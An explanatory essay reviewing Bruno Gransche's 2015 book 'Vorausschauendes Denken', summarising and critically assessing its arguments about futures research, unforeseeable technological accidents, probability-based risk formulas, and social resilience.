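# Bruno Gransche's "Vorausschauendes Denken" (2015): foresight beyond statistics and calculation

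## The book, its question and the field of futures research

Bruno Gransche's *Vorausschauendes Denken* (2015) is a 456-page German monograph on how people can act sensibly when they cannot know what their actions will lead to. The title means "forward-looking thinking", and the subtitle means "philosophy and futures research beyond statistics and calculation". Futures research (Zukunftsforschung) is the science-based study of possible futures and of people's ideas about them. Governments and companies commission much of this work. The book's publisher is transcript, based in Bielefeld, and the electronic edition is free to read.

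The book began as a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, which Gransche submitted to Heidelberg University in April 2013 under the title "In Zukunft im Unfall" (roughly, "in future, in the accident"). Martin Gessmann was the first examiner and Christoph Hubig the second. Gransche wrote it between 2010 and 2013 at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe, where he worked on foresight, technology assessment and civil security, and he thanks the institute for taking on a philosopher, which it did not usually do (pp. 7–9). He therefore describes futures research as an insider. He wanted to introduce philosophers and futures researchers to each other's fields, and he attributes the book's length to having to explain each side's standards to the other.

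Gransche starts from the premise that to choose between two courses of action, a person must be able to tell them apart by their consequences. He argues that technical and social systems have become intertwined, and that each choice now has so many effects that decision-makers can take in fewer and fewer of them. The alternatives become hard to distinguish, and deliberate action comes to resemble a game of chance (p. 12). He thinks that looking further ahead along the chains of cause and effect works in complicated situations but fails in complex ones.

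Chapter 1 of "Vorausschauendes Denken" surveys what futures researchers have learned. Chapter 2 examines present-day technology and introduces the neo-danger (Neogefahr), Gransche's term for a possible harm that people bring about but can neither foresee nor attribute to a decision. Chapter 3 moves from risk strategies to social resilience, a society's ability to cope with events it did not anticipate. Chapter 4 adds narrative and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and chapter 5 groups accident, chance, sudden idea and innovation under one concept, Akzidenz.

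### From utopia to foresight

Gransche begins the history of futures research with utopia (pp. 33–39), because anyone who wants to change something has to picture a state of affairs that does not exist yet. Thomas More put his ideal state on a remote island in 1516. This distance let him and his successors criticise their own societies under cover of fiction, without supposing that anyone would build the alternative. In the early twentieth century the philosopher Ernst Bloch reinterpreted utopia as something not yet real, a picture that helps to bring about what it shows. In the 1960s the philosopher Georg Picht defined it as the image of a condition that purposeful action can produce, so it comes before any planning. Futures researchers have dropped Bloch's belief that history has a goal, but they still believe that the future is open and that people can shape it.

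The field also has military origins. During and after the Second World War, American planners used statistics, game theory and the first computers, and defence money helped think tanks such as the RAND Corporation grow. Many of their forecasts extended existing trends. The oil crisis of 1973 showed how badly prediction could fail (p. 44).

Ossip K. Flechtheim, a political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States, tried to join the two strands. In 1943 he coined the word "futurology" for a discipline that would combine forecasting, planning and a philosophy of the future. He wanted it to help abolish war and hunger and protect nature, among other things (pp. 47–50). The word did not last. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French pioneer of the field, rejected it in 1964 because the ending "-logy" would suggest that a science could say with certainty what will happen. Flechtheim replied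 that people everywhere could at least understand the word.

Since the late 1980s "foresight" has largely taken its place. Gransche uses the term as his own institute does, for the practical, participatory branch of futures research. In this structured process, experts and lay people work through several distant futures to prepare decisions in the present (p. 63). He admits that the label is loose. Many forecasters simply adopted it once a few prestigious foresight projects had made funding easier to get under that name (p. 59).

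Forecast, anticipation and foresight are easily confused. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or with what probability. An anticipation is a present expectation of a possible event or consequence that can inform a decision. For example, a household that keeps candles in case of a power cut anticipates one without forecasting it. Foresight is the organised work of making such expectations explicit, comparing them and asking what they mean for action now. Much of the field gave up on exact forecasts long ago, but Gransche goes further and claims that anticipation also fails for some events.

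Futures research still depends heavily on anticipation, as its usual methods show (pp. 78–81). In a Delphi survey, which RAND developed, researchers put a set of theses to experts separately and anonymously, send them a summary of the answers and ask again. Each expert compares their own estimate with the group's and either moves closer to the group or gives reasons for not doing so. The anonymity keeps forceful personalities from dominating. Researchers seldom go far beyond a second round, because opinions hardly converge further after that.

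Scenario work goes back to Herman Kahn's war games in the 1950s. Participants start from one present and follow several paths that diverge at branching points and disruptive events, so the range of outcomes widens like a funnel. They can then pick the future they want and trace the steps back from it, which practitioners call backcasting.

Both methods collect what people can already imagine, and people are bad at imagining change. Gransche cites an experiment by the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, *The End of History Illusion* (2013), with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Participants of every age reported that they had changed a great deal in the past decade but expected to change little in the next. The psychologists suspect that when people find a change hard to imagine, they conclude that it is unlikely (pp. 76–77). The experiment is good evidence of a bias,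 which a method can try to correct, but it does not show that any change is impossible to imagine.

"Wild cards" are closer to Gransche's theme. These are sudden events of low probability and large effect, such as a meteorite strike or the collapse of the Soviet Union. No single wild card can be foreseen, but as a class they happen too often to ignore. Some researchers look for faint early signs of them. Gransche replies that an event detected this way was not a wild card (pp. 80–81). His reply settles the matter by definition and leaves open how many serious surprises come without warning.

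Much of futures research was already "beyond statistics", in the words of the subtitle, when the book appeared. In a ranking of methods used across nearly 800 foresight exercises, the four most common were all qualitative, and only two of the top twenty, trend extrapolation and modelling, were quantitative (p. 74).

### What a futures researcher can study

Whether futures research counts as science has been disputed from the start. Picht asked in 1967 whether futurology could be anything other than perverted science, since a science needs an object and the future does not exist yet (p. 52). Gransche concedes that the field's terminology is unsettled, partly because contractors relabel their products for the market, and that its results are hard to check because researchers study people, who remember, imitate one another and lie (pp. 83–84). He concludes that scientific quality separates serious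 from unserious work within the field and cannot be granted or denied to the field as a whole (p. 92). He counts as unserious the "trend gurus" who sell catchy terms such as "Silverpreneure" without disclosing how they arrived at them.

Gransche acknowledges that serious researchers are under pressure too, because clients pay for foresight projects and sometimes want particular results. He describes the line between presenting findings to suit a client and falsifying them as fluid (pp. 102–103). His own institute did commissioned research, which gives his account some weight.

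Gransche gets around Picht's objection with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between present futures, meaning the future as people now imagine it, and future presents, meaning the states of affairs that later arrive. Holiday plans, weather reports and economic projections are all about future presents, but they exist only as present futures, and nobody can know now which of them will match (p. 93). Researchers can study present futures as they study other ideas, so futures research is a special kind of research into the present (p. 97). This makes the field more respectable but limits it, since researchers can tell a client what people expect and why, but not what will happen. Still, present futures can affect what happens because people act on them, as when a rumoured shortage leads shoppers to empty the shelves.

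Gransche draws here on Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Technikzukünfte als Forschungsgegenstand der Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften*, a short essay on "technology futures" as a subject for the humanities and social sciences, Grunwald argues that people make such futures rather than discover them. Scientists' scenarios, research managers' visions and film-makers' science fiction are all made today, so they reflect today's knowledge, values and interests. Many futures circulate because people in the present disagree. In his view, the reason to study them is self-understanding rather than better prediction. His earlier collection, *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (2012), already called for a "hermeneutics" of technology futures, arguing that debates based on poorly understood futures stay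 blind.

Grunwald and Gransche both think that ideas of the future need interpreting, but for different purposes. Grunwald hopes to make public argument about technology more transparent, and he interprets what people have already written, modelled or filmed. Gransche is worried about harmful consequences that no one has imagined, which even careful interpretation of the present futures in circulation would miss.

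### Openness, complexity and the Promethean gap

Gransche borrows two more terms from Luhmann to explain why such consequences should be multiplying. Futurization is an increase in how open the future appears in the present, and defuturization is a decrease. Extinction used to be a very clear case of defuturization, because a species that had died out could not return. Biotechnology has made its return a possibility again (p. 13). Gransche writes as if such revivals were already feasible, which overstates what biotechnology could do in 2015. The closest anyone had come was a cloned Pyrenean ibex that lived for a few minutes in 2003. But his point requires only that people now regard the return as possible.

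Decisions need defuturization, because nobody can choose among unlimited options. Statistics, models and simulations narrow the options by treating a situation as if the details they leave out did not matter. Gransche's longest example is genetic testing (pp. 20–23). A test that assigns a healthy woman a probability of cancer opens up a future in which she is ill, and she may close it again by having surgery. Gransche cites a 2009 study of 211 women with a BRCA mutation, of whom 40 percent had both breasts removed and 45 percent both ovaries. Afterwards, he observes, no one can find out which of them would have fallen ill. The forecast changed what happened, so it can no longer be tested.

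That is right for the individual woman but not for a group, since researchers can compare women who had the operation with women who did not. The 90 percent reduction in breast cancer risk that he himself mentions is the kind of figure such comparisons yield. The example is also a little loaded, because he introduces it through consumer tests built on weak correlations, whereas BRCA mutations carry some of the highest inherited cancer risks known.

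Gransche holds that people cannot simplify the systems that produce these troubling new possibilities, because the systems are complex and not merely complicated. In the book, complexity means a unity of many very different things with many very different interdependencies. A watchmaker can take apart a complicated thing like a clock and understand it piece by piece, but simplifying a complex whole in that way destroys it, because the relations among the parts made it what it was (pp. 23–24). He infers that only more complex solutions can match complex problems, ideally from groups of people working with machines. He also acknowledges that the added technology brings problems of its own.

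Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, had already named this predicament the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can bring about and what they can imagine. He called modern people inverted utopians because they can make what they cannot imagine, whereas utopians imagine what they cannot make (p. 16).

Gransche goes further than Anders. He distinguishes making (Herstellen), where the maker controls the result, from setting off (anstellen), which is what genetic engineers and computer scientists increasingly do when they start processes that grow, reproduce or evolve by their own dynamics. Anstellen can mean switching something on, but also getting up to mischief. One asks adults what they have done, and children what they have "angestellt" (p. 12). Anders saw imagination falling behind, whereas Gransche holds that what people now set off is unimaginable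 in principle (p. 16). This does not follow from the loss of control alone. A forest fire also runs by its own dynamics once lit, and people can imagine its course well enough.

Gransche connects these ideas through the figure of Prometheus (pp. 14–17). In the tragedy by Aeschylus, Prometheus knows everything that is to come but can do nothing about it, because he is chained to a rock. Such knowledge also presupposes a world in which everything is fixed. Modern people are in the reverse position, able to do more and more while knowing less and less about what will come of it. Gransche suggests that this short-sighted Prometheus lacks the skill of Hermes, the messenger god and interpreter. When nobody can know what will happen, someone has to read the signs of what could happen, and do so with prudence, the quality that Hermes finds lacking in Prometheus in the play. Gransche calls futures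 researchers the "Promethean guild" and wants them to learn from the philosophers and literary scholars who study interpretation. The play fits this partnership slightly awkwardly, since Hermes appears in it as Zeus's envoy, sent to force a secret out of Prometheus.

Gransche's central thesis (p. 24) is that some accidents and chance events are now unforeseeable even in principle, and that existing risk strategies cannot cope with them because those strategies depend wholly or partly on anticipation. People can anticipate only what they can imagine, and today's inverted utopians cannot imagine what they set off, so better anticipation cannot be the remedy.

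## The case against calculating the future

Gransche spreads the argument for his central thesis over the introduction and the third chapter (pp. 24, 212–219). Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Every classical strategy for handling risk depends on anticipations.
2. People can anticipate only what they can imagine.
3. Some accidents that modern technology makes possible lie beyond what anyone can imagine.
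4. So better anticipation cannot be the remedy for those accidents.

The conclusion follows from the premises and is fairly modest, since it covers only unimaginable accidents. Gransche sometimes writes as though he had shown more. On p. 212 he states without qualification that anticipation in complex systems is impossible, which would also rule out any expectations about the weather or the economy.

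The third premise is in effect the claim that neo-dangers exist. The second is less obvious than it looks, because it depends largely on what counts as imagining. Someone who has never pictured a particular failure can still expect a new chemical plant to fail somehow, and build it away from the town. Engineers also run simulations partly to find outcomes that nobody had pictured. Gransche would reply that a model always leaves out part of reality (pp. 12–13), which is true, but its results can still surprise the people who built it.

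### Three stages of handling risk

Gransche sorts the classical strategies into three stages (pp. 213–216). In the first, people simply accept the risks of acting. Sailors who took a storm for Poseidon's anger could offer him a sacrifice, which made the risks easier to accept. In the second, people use technology, in a broad sense that includes rules and routines, to make their actions succeed reliably and to limit the harm they accept along the way. Gransche follows Christoph Hubig, his second examiner, who describes the aim as the largest possible ratio of chances to risks. The safeguards have risks of their own, which Gransche calls risk potentials.

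At the third stage, people allow for errors in the calculation. A harm they expected may not occur, or one they did not expect may. Reinsurers, who insure insurers, have sold cover against such errors since the fourteenth century.

He claims that all three stages presuppose anticipation (p. 216). That is doubtful for plain acceptance, since a sailor who accepts whatever comes need not expect anything in particular. The claim is more plausible for safeguards and insurance, although even a reinsurer building a general reserve needs to guess only the size of future losses, not their causes.

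His favourite evidence that imagination sets the limit is a German term from reactor safety, "größter anzunehmender Unfall" (GAU), the greatest assumable accident. Gransche takes it to mark the worst that people can imagine. He sees no reason why the damage should stay within that limit, and he points out that Germans soon needed the word "Super-GAU" for something even worse (pp. 216–217). This is a fair warning against complacency, but in reactor engineering the term refers to the worst accident that a plant must be able to withstand. Engineers can imagine worse accidents and decide not to design for them, usually because they think them too unlikely to justify the cost. If they are wrong, the error lies in their judgement rather than their imagination. Gransche himself remarks that more anticipation, for instance that water fills cellars, could have prevented the Fukushima disaster (p.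 219).

### The fencer and the virus

Gransche also argues that preparing for the wrong event can do harm. A fencer who expects an attack on the left moves the foil to the left and exposes the right. Fencers therefore start from a middle position, where they can meet any attack about equally well (p. 218). Gransche adds in a footnote that the opponent sees the early move and attacks the exposed side, so acting on the expectation makes it false. He thinks expensive precautions expose a society in the same way, because they tie up resources and organise everything around one expected event, which makes any other event more dangerous.

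The fencing image fits threats that look for an exposed side, such as burglars and hostile armies, better than it fits floods. A fencer in the middle position also still anticipates a good deal, namely one opponent, standing in front, with a blade. The example shows that narrow expectations can be harmful, which is a reason to prefer broad ones.

Gransche's example of wasted preparation is the swine flu vaccine. German states bought 34 million doses, had almost 29 million left over and lost 239 million euros (p. 218). He calls the spending ultimately pointless, though he acknowledges the politicians' dilemma, since having too little vaccine in a severe epidemic would have been far worse. His judgment relies on hindsight. The leftover doses don't show that buying them was a mistake, just as the absence of a fire doesn't show that insuring a house was foolish.

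Gransche gives a virus made in a laboratory as an example of something worse than waste (p. 205). Researchers in Rotterdam altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it passed easily between ferrets, the animals whose response to flu is closest to that of humans. They hoped to prepare for a strain that might arise naturally, and argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gransche objects that such a strain might never have arisen naturally, so people had responded to a hypothetical danger by making it real. He describes the biology loosely, as if H5N1 could not infect people before. It had infected people since 1997, mostly through contact with poultry, but it did not spread easily between mammals.

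The case is good evidence that a risk calculation can lead people to create the thing they fear. It gives little support to the claim about unimaginable accidents, because critics and researchers were arguing about a release of the virus that both could picture clearly. The researchers suspended their work during the dispute.

Gransche does not reject precaution as such. He considers seat belts and emergency exits sensible because they cost little and help a great deal, even if a belt occasionally kills someone (p. 219). He also considers probability calculations useful for familiar accidents whose effects people can weigh and calculate (p. 213). He would give up only impossible anticipations (p. 224), but he offers no way to tell beforehand which ones are impossible. Anyone who could point to a particular accident and call it impossible to anticipate would already have anticipated it. In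 practice, his advice can only concern what share of resources to spend on dangers that people can name and what share to keep free for the rest.

### Probability as a fiction

Gransche also makes a more philosophical argument against calculation, drawing on the Italian sociologist Elena Esposito (pp. 93–97). Esposito builds on Luhmann's distinction between present futures, which are our present ideas of the future, and future presents, which are what actually happens. A future present has only one outcome, so tomorrow will be either rainy or dry even if the forecast gives a 75 percent chance of rain. Probability, which the economist George Shackle called a distribution of certainty, belongs to present futures. People who calculate with probabilities treat the future as if it were already settled and they only lacked information about it.

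Esposito calls this a fiction and compares it with the modern novel, which appeared at about the same time. Gransche adds that readers of novels know they are reading fiction, whereas users of probabilities have forgotten that they are dealing with fiction too (p. 381). The fiction is still socially useful, because calculated odds help people agree, and decision-makers who followed them are blamed less for an unlikely disaster (p. 94).

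This account is perceptive about why committees like probabilities, but it leaves out too much about what probabilities are. Gransche quotes Esposito's statement that probability theory had nothing to do with the actual course of the world, and corrects it only by noting that forecasts can change what people do (p. 95). But probabilities also have a simpler connection to the world. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days when forecasters gave a 70 percent chance of rain, people can learn something about the weather from their figures. If it rains on only 30, the forecasters are doing badly, and anyone who kept a record can show it.

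Near the end of the book, Gransche partly accepts this, writing that probabilities are informative at most for large numbers of cases and never for an individual case (p. 382). If they can be informative about large numbers of cases, he has given up the claim that they have nothing to do with the world. Ruling them out for individual cases is too strict, because a patient choosing between two operations has good reason to ask how many earlier patients survived each, even though he or she will undergo only one of them, once.

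### Probability times damage

The book's most specific criticism is of the formula insurers and engineers use to define risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do. Gransche argues that extreme damage raises the product so much that the risk remains unacceptable even when the probability is almost arbitrarily small (p. 216).

This is arithmetically wrong for any finite damage. If an accident would kill a billion people but has a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths is 0.001, which is less than people accept from many everyday activities. Whatever limit one sets on expected deaths, a small enough probability keeps the accident below it. Gransche therefore needs either unlimited damage or a reason to distrust very small probabilities.

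Treating damage as unbounded rules out too much. Multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an unbounded risk, so every action with even a tiny chance of such a disaster would be forbidden. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money from a victim by threatening an absurdly large but very improbable harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, discusses the worry that a rule of this kind would prohibit almost anything if the claimed harm were big enough. Doing nothing would be forbidden too, because it also has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. Gransche comes close to this point when he notes that a ban on research replaces hypothetical harms with the certain harm of leaving problems unsolved (p. 204).

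Distrust of small probabilities is much easier to defend. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated the chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To get the chance that matters, one has to add the case in which it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

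P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and, if it is, a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The possibility that the calculation is right contributes just under 1 in a million to the overall chance, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. In Ord and colleagues' own example, a reported chance of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

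Two kinds of evidence offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a serious error is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases. Neither figure comes from reactor safety or genetics, so they give an order of magnitude at best, but that is enough when the probabilities being assessed are extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning, so a court assessing the machine's safety would learn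 more from the chance of an error in the physics.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as well make the true risk smaller as larger. But when the calculated risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

This is the best support for Gransche's distrust of the formula, but it does not lead to his conclusion. His third stage already includes errors in the calculation, and he dismisses it as more of the same logic (p. 216). Ord and colleagues stay within that logic, and their remedy for a doubtful calculation is a second one. Real independence is hard to get, since two teams may share a theory or a textbook. But if a second team reaches the same result by an independent route, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in a million. With the numbers used above, the total drops from 11 in a million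 back to about 1 in a million.

The formula cannot handle a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, because someone has to identify a catastrophe before anyone can put a number on it. Gransche's argument holds on this point, whether or not his arithmetic is right.

### The gene test

Gransche draws two more terms from his example of genetic testing. The Delphi effect is the power of forecasts to create realities, named after the oracle whose prophecies influenced politics (and unrelated to the Delphi survey). The reverse is the Cassandra effect, named after the Trojan seer whose true prophecies nobody believed (p. 23).

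Gransche's figures for the 211 women with BRCA mutations are correct. They come from *Uptake of risk-reducing surgery in unaffected women at high risk*, by Evans, Lalloo and colleagues (2009), who recorded them at a regional genetics centre in north-west England. But Gransche leaves out the paper's other 3,515 women, who had a raised risk of breast cancer and no known mutation. Of those with a lifetime risk of 40 to 45 percent, 6.4 percent had their breasts removed, compared with 1.8 percent of those with a risk of 25 to 32 percent. Among the carriers, 52 percent of women with a BRCA1 mutation had their ovaries removed, compared with 28 percent of those with BRCA2. *Uptake of risk-reducing salpingo-oophorectomy in women carrying a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation* gives lifetime risks of ovarian cancer of 39 to 65 percent for BRCA1 and 10 to 37 percent for BRCA2. On the whole, the women chose surgery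 when their risk was high and seldom when it was moderate, so they do not seem to have treated the predictions as an oracle.

A forecast alone does not determine what people do, either. *Precise, Genotype-First Breast Cancer Prevention* reports on carriers who learned of their mutation through an Estonian research biobank. In an earlier follow-up, 31 percent had had their ovaries removed, but none had had their breasts removed. Possible reasons include the short follow-up, local custom and the poor availability of breast reconstruction.

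Even after preventive surgery, the forecast for a single woman can sometimes be checked. Evans, Baildam and colleagues followed 550 women after preventive removal of a breast, and in 2 to 3.6 percent of cases the removed tissue already contained hidden disease. The forecast was easier to check for the group as a whole. Based on life tables and on women at risk who had not had surgery, the researchers expected more than 34 cancers in the breasts at risk, but none occurred.

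Researchers can also check the forecast against what happens to women who decline surgery. *Preventing breast and ovarian cancers in high-risk BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* describes a group of 325 carriers in Australia and New Zealand, only 21 percent of whom had their breasts removed. Over a median of nine years, 52 women in the group developed breast cancer and nine developed ovarian cancer. The Cassandra effect thus has a use that Gransche does not mention, because researchers can test a forecast when people fail to act on it.

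At the end of the book he returns to the subject with an imaginary patient who learns of a 9.6 percent risk of a disease (pp. 382–383). He argues that such a figure means little, because it can shift by "up to 40 percent" depending on which parent passed on the gene variant. The 40 percent comes from a genetic study in which one variant raised the risk of type 2 diabetes by 30 percent when it came from the father and lowered it by 10 percent when it came from the mother. These are relative changes, so a 9.6 percent risk would become about 12.5 percent or 8.6 percent. A patient might like to know which figure applies, but hardly anyone would decide differently because of it.

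He also wrongly attributes the effect to inheritance through the father's Y chromosome or the mother's mitochondria, using breast cancer risk as his example (p. 21). Women normally have no Y chromosome, and the variants lie on ordinary chromosomes, of which everyone gets one copy from each parent. In some regions, chemical marks switch off specifically the mother's or the father's copy, so the same variant can have different effects depending on which parent it came from.

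The effect is real. *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals* found more than 30 such effects, over a third of them with opposite influences from the two parents, and confirmed 87 percent of the associations that could be tested in Estonian and Norwegian data. So Gransche is right that new findings can revise a genetic forecast, but they improve the forecast by adding information.

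Most variants in consumer tests shift a person's risk only slightly. But more than 60 percent of women with a harmful BRCA mutation develop breast cancer at some point, compared with about 13 percent of women in general.

### What forecasting records show

Gransche's sweeping claim on p. 212 that anticipation in complex systems is impossible is the easiest part of the case to test. Weather is complex by his own definition, since oceans, clouds, ice and forests all affect one another. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points and look at how far the results spread, rather than trying to imagine every combination. Their skill is considerable, though it fades within about two weeks. The US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors after each season, and its three-day forecasts of a storm's path now miss by less than half as much, on average, as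 in the early 1990s.

Gransche could answer that forecasts don't change the weather. He is most worried about systems in which people and technology act on each other, and the forecasting record there is shorter and patchier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with the results a year later. The median forecaster expected the best AI system to solve 40 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 percent. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Although one year is a short horizon and errors in the same direction can add up over several years, forecasters who came this close were not just guessing.

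Both records leave out events that nobody thought to ask about, which is where Gransche's argument applies best. Forecasters are scored only on the questions they are asked, so missing such an event doesn't lower their scores. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would have to start from past disasters and look for anyone who had described them beforehand. Such people would be easy to find for two of Gransche's own examples. The scientists who altered H5N1 knew what its escape could mean, and at Fukushima, as he writes, people had noticed the problems and failed to act on them (p. 201).

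## Coping without prediction, and how readers received the proposal

People still have to deal with accidents that nobody can foresee. Gransche therefore asks what turns a mishap into a disaster, and answers that it depends largely on what people had expected (pp. 206–213).

Gransche takes his terms from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. Experience is the past as people carry it with them now, including what they have inherited from earlier generations. Expectation is the future as they now hope for it, fear it or work it out. Koselleck pictured experience as a space, because memories lie in it side by side rather than in date order, and expectation as a horizon, because it recedes as you walk towards it. In a village where children lived much as their parents had, experience was a fairly good guide to the future. As change speeds up, experience goes out of date sooner, and people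 come to expect more while having less relevant experience to base their expectations on (p. 209).

The philosopher Odo Marquard thought that this turns adults back into children. Their own experience no longer helps them, so they rely on hearsay, go back to school and grow fond of fictions (pp. 210–211). Gransche adds that even experimental physicists carry out only a fraction of the experiments behind their theories. That example somewhat weakens Marquard's point. Relying on colleagues' measurements doesn't make a physicist childlike, because other laboratories can repeat them, and second-hand experience of this kind is often more reliable than one's own.

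### Disaster as failed expectation

Gransche bases the link between expectation and disaster on the work of the disaster researcher Daniel Lorenz, who holds that a change becomes a disaster if and only if it makes basic expectations impossible to fulfil (pp. 211–212). On this view, a flood may be a disaster in a town that trusted its dyke but a nuisance in one where people build on stilts. The view is attractive because people who cannot change an event can sometimes change their expectations.

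Gransche compares three cases (pp. 235–237). He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 shocked people so deeply because nobody could imagine the familiar holiday jet as a weapon. The train crash at Eschede in 1998, which killed more than a hundred people, was easier to absorb, since everyone knows that metal can fail. A heatwave in the summer of 2003 caused more than 70,000 additional deaths in Europe, yet few people remember it as a disaster. It had no clear beginning or end and produced no dramatic pictures, so it was hard to tell as a story.

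The first of these claims is wrong as stated. Tom Clancy's bestseller *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. But the 9/11 Commission later listed imagination among the government's failures, so the possibility had been taken seriously by few of the people in a position to act on it.

The heatwave example is perceptive, but it raises a problem for the definition of disaster as failed expectation. By that definition, a summer that killed 70,000 people without unsettling the public's view of the world was hardly a disaster. One could reply that the expectations of 70,000 families did fail, separately and out of public view. But Gransche calls the neglect of the heatwave a blind spot, and that judgment requires some measure of disaster other than what the public expected. The number of deaths is the obvious candidate, although he refuses on ethical grounds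 to rank disasters by it.

### Resilience as a fourth stage

Gransche adds social resilience, which is meant to work without anticipation, as a fourth stage to the three classical stages of handling risk (pp. 213, 219–225). The idea comes partly from ecology, where a forest's resilience is the amount of fire, storm or erosion it can take before it stops working as a forest and turns into steppe or desert. People, unlike trees, can interpret what has happened to them and reorganise, and Gransche counts the ability to come out of a shock better than before as part of resilience. The essayist Nassim Taleb uses a separate word for this, "antifragile", but Gransche objects that nothing can get better unless it remains recognisably the same thing (p. 221).

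A clear advantage of resilience over risk calculation is that once an event has occurred, it no longer matters how probable it was or whether anyone had thought of it. The drawback, as Gransche admits, is that resilience only helps afterwards (p. 224).

He also claims that resilience and anticipation compete. His fencing example was meant to show that preparing for one event can leave a society more exposed to others, in which case better anticipations are not simply a gain (p. 223). He even accuses agencies that try to predict the unthinkable of weakening the systems they want to protect (p. 225). Preparation can have this effect, but it doesn't always. A stockpile of one vaccine is useless in an earthquake, but a larger ambulance service set up for an epidemic would help in both.

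Gransche quotes the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who took a more cautious view in 1988. Banning a dangerous drug is anticipation, and maintaining an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases is resilience. Wildavsky thought that a society needs both and asked in what proportion and under which conditions, but Gransche does not specify a proportion.

It is also unclear how anyone can prepare without knowing what to prepare for. Gransche writes that resilience is always the resilience of something against something (p. 223). A dyke and a food store, for example, help against different things. The best answer is that very different shocks tend to have the same few effects, such as cutting off people's power, water, food or news. A town with a backup for each can cope with many events its planners never listed. This is close to what Gransche calls an all-hazards approach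 (p. 224).

But someone still had to expect that the water might fail. The planners now anticipate effects instead of causes, which is a gain because there are far fewer effects to think of. They are still anticipating, though, while Gransche promises an attitude without anticipations (p. 220). The planners' list also comes from past shocks, so a neo-danger might have an effect that is not on it.

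### What a resilient society can do

Gransche adopts Lorenz's division of social resilience into three capacities and keeps their English names (pp. 226–234). Adaptive capacity is the ability to form new structures and expectations when circumstances change. Gransche compares it to the immune system of someone in a lecture hall in February, which forms new antibodies against that winter's viruses. France adapted in this sense after the 2003 heatwave, when the authorities learned to anticipate the next one and set up heat warnings and registers of old people living alone.

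Societies must imagine new structures before they can build them. Gransche concedes that adaptive capacity therefore suffers from the inverted utopian's weak imagination (p. 229), which means that part of resilience has the same weakness as risk management.

Gransche puts more hope in coping capacity, the ability to give a mishap a place in one's life or history while admitting that it was one. Someone who reinterprets a car crash as a test sent by God has adjusted his expectations until nothing has gone wrong. Gransche finds it more grown-up to admit that the crash was a mishap and ask what can come of it. He plays on the German word for disappointment, *Enttäuschung*, which literally means the removal of a deception (p. 232).

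Learning from accidents requires survivors, as Gransche recognizes when he writes that a system must not fall apart before it can benefit from the disturbance (pp. 232–233). His best suggestion is that people who create neo-dangers should experience as many disappointments as possible before they release anything (p. 232). In practice this would mean small trials that somebody can stop. Aviation became safe partly through accidents, but even after the worst crash there were still investigators to study it and other aircraft to improve.

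The method works less well for genetically altered organisms, because nobody can recall a plant or a virus that is already reproducing outdoors. The important decision therefore comes before the first accident, and people have to base it on anticipation or refuse to go ahead. Gransche has some sympathy for refusal, since he is persuaded by the sociologist Charles Perrow's conclusion that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist (p. 194).

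Participative capacity is the extent to which people can organise themselves and use the other abilities. It depends on money, power, language and education, among other things, so the same danger threatens some people more than others. Aid workers who impose arrangements that do not fit local life can leave a community more dependent on help than before, even if the same measures worked elsewhere. For the same reason, Gransche argues, the results of a foresight project cannot simply be transferred from one society to another, and he criticises trend researchers who observe something in Japan and declare it a global megatrend (p. 234). This is perhaps the chapter's most practical conclusion, and it does not depend on whether any accidents are unimaginable.

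### Stories and the expectations they pass on

Gransche adds a concept of his own, weaving capacity, which is the ability to connect a break with what went before (p. 233). No one has enough experience to do this alone, so people draw on what earlier generations left them, most of it passed down in stories, proverbs and customs. He therefore turns to narrative and hermeneutics.

The French philosopher Paul Ricœur held that a plot turns a sequence of incidents into a whole (p. 230). An incident interrupts the story but also carries it forward. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had listed redness, the moon and Napoleon as things with nothing in common except that someone thinks of them together. Gransche shows how easily a story can connect them in one sentence: Napoleon saw the half-moon on the red ground of the Ottoman army's colours and gave battle at Abukir (p. 302). This ease is also slightly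 worrying, because a storyteller can connect almost anything.

Stories also pass on schemas, bundles of linked expectations that people call up as a whole (p. 296). Gransche's example is a first visit to a bar (pp. 381–383). Someone who knows bars only from films and other people's stories can guess who will take their order and will expect to pay. A schema leaves details open, so it still helps when the bar differs from the ones in the stories.

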